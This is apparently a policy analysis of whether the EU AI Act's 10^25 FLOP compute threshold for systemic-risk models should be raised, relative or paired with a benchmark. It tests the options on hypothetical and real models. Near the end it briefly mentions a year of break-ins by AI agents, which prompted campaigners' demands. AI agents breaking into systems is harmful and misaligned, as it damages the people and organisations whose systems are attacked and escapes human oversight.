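ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while EU lawmakers were still negotiating a law about AI systems. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, large models like the one behind ChatGPT led lawmakers to add a parallel regime for general-purpose models, with compute thresholds to identify them. CERRE criticises these one-dimensional thresholds as a significant shift away from the Act's original approach, which was technologically neutral and focused on how people use a system.

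As late as November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose AI models. That December, negotiators agreed on two tiers of binding rules, with the upper tier starting at 10^25 FLOP.

The recitals explain why the Act uses compute but don't derive the figure. The best clue to how it was chosen is its position relative to the models of the time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the threshold, to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. According to the German trade-press article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, the Commission has put models of the GPT-4 and Gemini class at roughly this scale, although their developers have not published exact figures. When negotiators agreed on the threshold, it therefore covered GPT-4, probably Google's largest Gemini model, and few others.

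Two months earlier, in October 2023, President Biden's executive order had required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level no known model had reached. The EU set its threshold ten times lower to cover the leading models already on sale, while the American threshold was meant for the next generation.

### How far the leading models have moved

By July 2025, xAI had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, according to Epoch AI's estimate. That is 25 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier, and the increase is close to the fourfold annual growth that Heim and Koessler reported. The EU threshold is half of GPT-4's estimated training compute and a fiftieth of Grok 4's. If growth had continued at the same rate, the largest training runs would have reached about 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, but this is an extrapolation,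 and developers rarely publish the figures that would confirm it.

If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it increases tenfold about every 20 months. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP in August 2025 would therefore have returned it to roughly its December 2023 level relative to the largest runs. By December 2026, 10^26 FLOP would have been less than a thirtieth of the extrapolated largest run.

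The number of models above the threshold has also grown, but the available counts measure different things. The Commission counted a handful of companies in late 2024, while Bertuzzi expected tens of models in April 2026. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Many of these came from the same few developers, and some may never have been on sale in the EU. Several releases can also count as one model under the Guidelines.

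The Code of Practice's safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to a July 2025 statement by its drafters, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They accepted that 10^25 may have been appropriate when the Act passed and the threshold caught a handful of models, but cited estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years.

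Because of that mismatch, the Commission would judge a company with a mid-sized model against commitments designed for companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

However, counting models exaggerates the burden if one provider has several. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, SaferAI founder Campos (2025) gives the example of a developer that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. If the developer can show that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, the Code requires little extra work on them. Companies whose only large model is an ordinary one therefore have the most to gain from a higher threshold.

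AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted in July that the 10^25 FLOP threshold captured all the frontier models of the day. The threshold's weakness was that it had also begun to capture many other models.

### Testing the options on six models

The Commission could keep the 10^25 threshold and let providers of weaker models contest their classification. Alternatively, it could raise the threshold, tie it to the leading models, or add a capability benchmark. Whether each option works depends on which models it puts in the systemic-risk tier.

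Assume, as in the cases of Rowan and Spruce, that the leading models used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Birch's model matches them with only 6 × 10^24. Alder's used 3 × 10^25 but is far behind because of poor data. A new company, Willow, matches the leaders with 6 × 10^25 by using better methods. Spruce used 2 × 10^26, but its finished model is weak. The one real model is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 and which newer models have long since overtaken. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that Austria's telecoms and media regulator, RTR, estimated the model's training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

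| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Matches the leaders? | 10^25 | 10^26 | A tenth of the largest run (5 × 10^25) | 10^26 or a benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | 6 × 10^24 | Yes | Out | Out | Out | In |
| Alder | 3 × 10^25 | No | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | No | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Willow | 6 × 10^25 | Yes | In | Out | In | In |
| Spruce | 2 × 10^26 | No | In | In | In | In |
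| A leading model | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | In | In | In | In |

The current threshold misses Birch and wrongly includes Alder, Llama and Spruce. Contesting the classification could remove Alder and perhaps Llama, since Meta has until August 2027 to notify the Commission and could send its arguments then. Spruce's provider would have a much harder case to make. Contesting needs no new law, and the AI Office would still know about every large model. But every provider of a weak model has to make its own case, and the Commission has to assess each one.

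Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP frees Alder and Llama from the presumption without any paperwork. It also frees Willow, which is the most serious mistake in the table because Willow's model is as capable as any on the market. The Commission would have to discover the model's capability itself and then designate it.

Setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would classify Willow and Alder correctly, and the threshold would rise automatically as the leading companies trained larger models. But a provider needs to know the threshold months before it starts training, so the Commission would have to publish a figure, perhaps once a year. Anyone could then multiply that figure by ten to learn how much compute the leading company had used. The Commission could hide this by rounding or by using outside estimates, but either would make the threshold somewhat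 less accurate.

A relative threshold would also let one company's decisions affect whether other companies' models met it. If a developer trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26, and Willow's model would fall below it without having changed. The largest run doesn't always produce the best model either. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier.

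Adding a benchmark is the only option that brings Birch into the systemic-risk tier. A benchmark alone would not remove Alder, because Article 51(3) lets the Commission "supplement" benchmarks, which suggests that they would add a route into the tier rather than replace the compute presumption. The last column of the table therefore combines a benchmark with a higher compute threshold. This combination misclassifies only Spruce, whose provider could still contest the classification.

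That result assumes a reliable benchmark. Willow knows its compute before it starts training but can only forecast its benchmark score, so the AI Office might not hear about its model until it was finished. The procedure is also slow compared with how often the tests need updating. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating their benchmarks every six months, but the objection period for a delegated act can last that long, and drafting the act takes more time. The Commission would probably have to define the testing method in the act and update the list of tests separately, but it is uncertain how much of the test it could leave out of the act.

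A compromise would be to keep 10^25 for notification and impose the systemic-risk duties only above 10^26, or on models that the Commission had found highly capable. The AI Office would still know about Willow's model early, and Alder would have little more to do than send a short form. The Commission couldn't make this change by delegated act, because Article 52(1) requires notification under the same capability condition that brings a model into the systemic-risk tier. The legislature would have to give notification its own condition.

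### The case against a higher number

The strongest reason not to raise the number is that developers can reach the same ability with less compute each year. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 three years later:

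10^25 ÷ 2^(36/8) ≈ 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP

One argument for lowering the threshold is that if GPT-4's abilities were worth regulating in 2023, the same abilities should be worth regulating in a model trained with a twentieth of the compute.

The legal test compares a model with the most advanced models, so a model that only equals GPT-4 in 2026 doesn't belong in the tier, however little compute it needed. Keeping the threshold low because old dangers remain dangerous would make sense if the law set a fixed level of danger. People who argue for this are objecting to the definition, as Hacker and colleagues do, and a delegated act can't change the definition.

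Efficiency still matters under the relative test because some developers are more efficient than others. DeepSeek's published figures for V3 (37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens) imply about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, a third of the current threshold and a thirtieth of 10^26. V3 nevertheless outscored GPT-4o in Hobbhahn and colleagues' demonstration.

A 10^26 threshold would have missed at least one leading American model too. In February 2025, Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick that its newly released Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model. Campos suggested in his talk that 10^26 would correspond to Claude 3 or greater, but that seems to overstate the threshold's coverage, since Claude 3 was an earlier generation than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Public estimates can easily be wrong when companies don't publish their figures, so before adopting 10^26,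 the Commission should use the figures that providers have already notified to check which leading models would fall below it.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 before the duties began in August 2025. It argued that 10^25 was too blunt and covered less capable models than the legislature had intended. But it acknowledged that a compute threshold can miss large performance gains that need relatively little compute. It proposed capability tests only as an optional alternative, because benchmarks saturate quickly and have no standard procedure.

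An optional test would help companies like Alder, which could take it to show that their models are weak. It would not catch Birch or Willow, since a company below the threshold has no reason to take a test that could bring it more duties. A benchmark meant to catch efficient models therefore has to be mandatory.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would also give the AI Office less information. Providers of models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP would no longer expect to notify the office, which would have to look for capable models among them. The office's small staff is a reason both for and against the change, since a few dozen safety specialists have little time to examine weak models or to search for strong ones that nobody has reported.

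Changing the threshold often would also make planning harder for developers, who choose chips and budgets months ahead. Bertuzzi describes the outdated threshold as a test of how well the law can adapt without losing predictability. A company planning a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP would want to know whether the threshold will be 10^25 or 10^26 when it starts training. The Commission could help by reviewing the threshold on fixed dates. The Code's chairs suggested reviewing the Code itself about every two years, but at fourfold annual growth the largest runs would be 16 times bigger by the next review.

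### Who has asked for what

Governments and safety experts have both pressed for the systemic-risk duties to cover fewer models, but for different reasons. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the regulatory burden on local firms. The experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, wanted the duties to apply only to the most advanced models. They had written the chapter's commitments for about a dozen companies, and a rule that covers hundreds of models might weaken those commitments and overstretch the AI Office.

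Their statement lists four tools for the Commission: updating the threshold, creating a "rapid and reliable" way to contest the presumption, exploring capability-based thresholds, and publishing enforcement priorities. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) summarised it as a call to increase the threshold. The statement doesn't propose a number, but this is a fair inference because the experts had complained that the threshold caught too many models. Campos said in August that the chairs had publicly suggested 10^26, and that this would substantially reduce the number of models the AI Office has to deal with.

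Bengio and others asked for a rapid way to contest the presumption, and seem to have wanted a faster and more predictable version of the Article 52(2) route. The Commission could provide this without a delegated act under Article 97 by adding a deadline for its decisions and a capability cut-off to its Guidelines.

Setting enforcement priorities would be even quicker. The experts wanted the Commission to state that the systemic-risk duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. Alder would then remain in the tier but have little to assess, because better models can do everything its model can. However, the statement wouldn't bind the courts, and the Commission could withdraw it after companies had planned around it.

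Bertuzzi also reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief the member states on its plan to update the threshold at a meeting of the AI Board on 18 September. The Commission preferred to keep the update separate from its wider simplification of EU digital rules, since it could revise the number itself by delegated act. The simplification went ahead without a change to the threshold.

Reviewing the threshold was one of the Commission's priorities for 2026, but the Commission had not published a proposal by August. By then it had completed the procedural rules for investigations and fines, which LexisNexis listed first among the priorities.

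Public discussion of the threshold had died down by the end of 2026. The AI Board met on 18 November, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions a review of technological developments, support for small companies, regulatory sandboxes and prohibited practices, but not the threshold. The Board's next meeting is due in early March 2027. By December, the Commission had apparently said nothing more definite in public than that the threshold was under review.

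The summer's incidents had changed what campaigners were asking for. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three AI policy organisations, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The organisations want full enforcement of the existing rules and a way for the EU to verify what providers report about their compute and test results. Verification would matter at any threshold, since a provider that understates its compute can avoid a threshold of 10^26 as easily as one of 10^25.

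These demands are compatible with a higher threshold, because the companies involved in the incidents train some of the largest models. But after a year of break-ins by AI agents, announcing that fewer models would face safety duties would be harder to defend than in 2025. The Commission could make the change easier to accept by adding a benchmark, so that the same act removed weak models from the presumption and brought in capable models trained with less compute.

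### Models already in the tier

If the threshold were raised, the presumption would no longer apply to models between 10^25 FLOP and the new threshold, but Article 51(1)(a) would still cover any whose capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

Suppose Alder and Willow both notified under the current rule, and the threshold then rises to 10^26. Alder's model is far behind the leaders, so the model would no longer meet either condition in Article 51(1). The Commission would have no decision to withdraw, because an uncontested notification doesn't lead to one. Alder could stop carrying out the systemic-risk duties and, if it had published the weights, rely on the open-source exemptions again. It should still write to the AI Office first, since the Act has no procedure for leaving the tier in this way and the Commission might disagree about the model's capabilities.

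Willow's model would legally stay in the tier because its capabilities match those of the leading models. In practice, though, Willow could point to the Commission's published leniency towards providers below the threshold. To be sure of keeping the model in the tier, the Commission would have to designate it, and would bear the burden of showing that it qualifies. The Commission should identify such models before the new threshold takes effect, using the information providers have already sent.

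A new threshold would have less effect on formal decisions. If the Commission had rejected Alder's arguments under Article 52(3), that rejection would be the legal basis for treating the model as one with systemic risk, and Alder would probably have to ask the Commission to withdraw the decision. A designation under Article 52(4) would also remain in force because it doesn't depend on the 10^25 figure. The provider could cite the new threshold in a request for reassessment, but training compute is only one of the criteria in Annex XIII.

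Past breaches would probably remain punishable if the Commission raised the threshold. Aspen, which trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and notified nobody, broke the law as it stood at the time. It could argue that it should benefit from the later, more lenient rule, as the EU Charter guarantees for criminal penalties. The Commission could reply that the higher threshold reflects later progress in AI and doesn't imply that Aspen's failure to notify was acceptable. A company in Aspen's position shouldn't delay its notification in the hope of a higher threshold.

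The change would also affect companies that modify other developers' models. If a company can't establish how much compute was used to train a model with systemic risk, the Guidelines' criterion for becoming its provider is using more than a third of the threshold to modify it. That limit would rise from about 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Cedar could then retrain such a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the estimated training compute of GPT-4, without meeting the criterion. If the Commission raises the threshold, it should therefore revise this rule at the same time.
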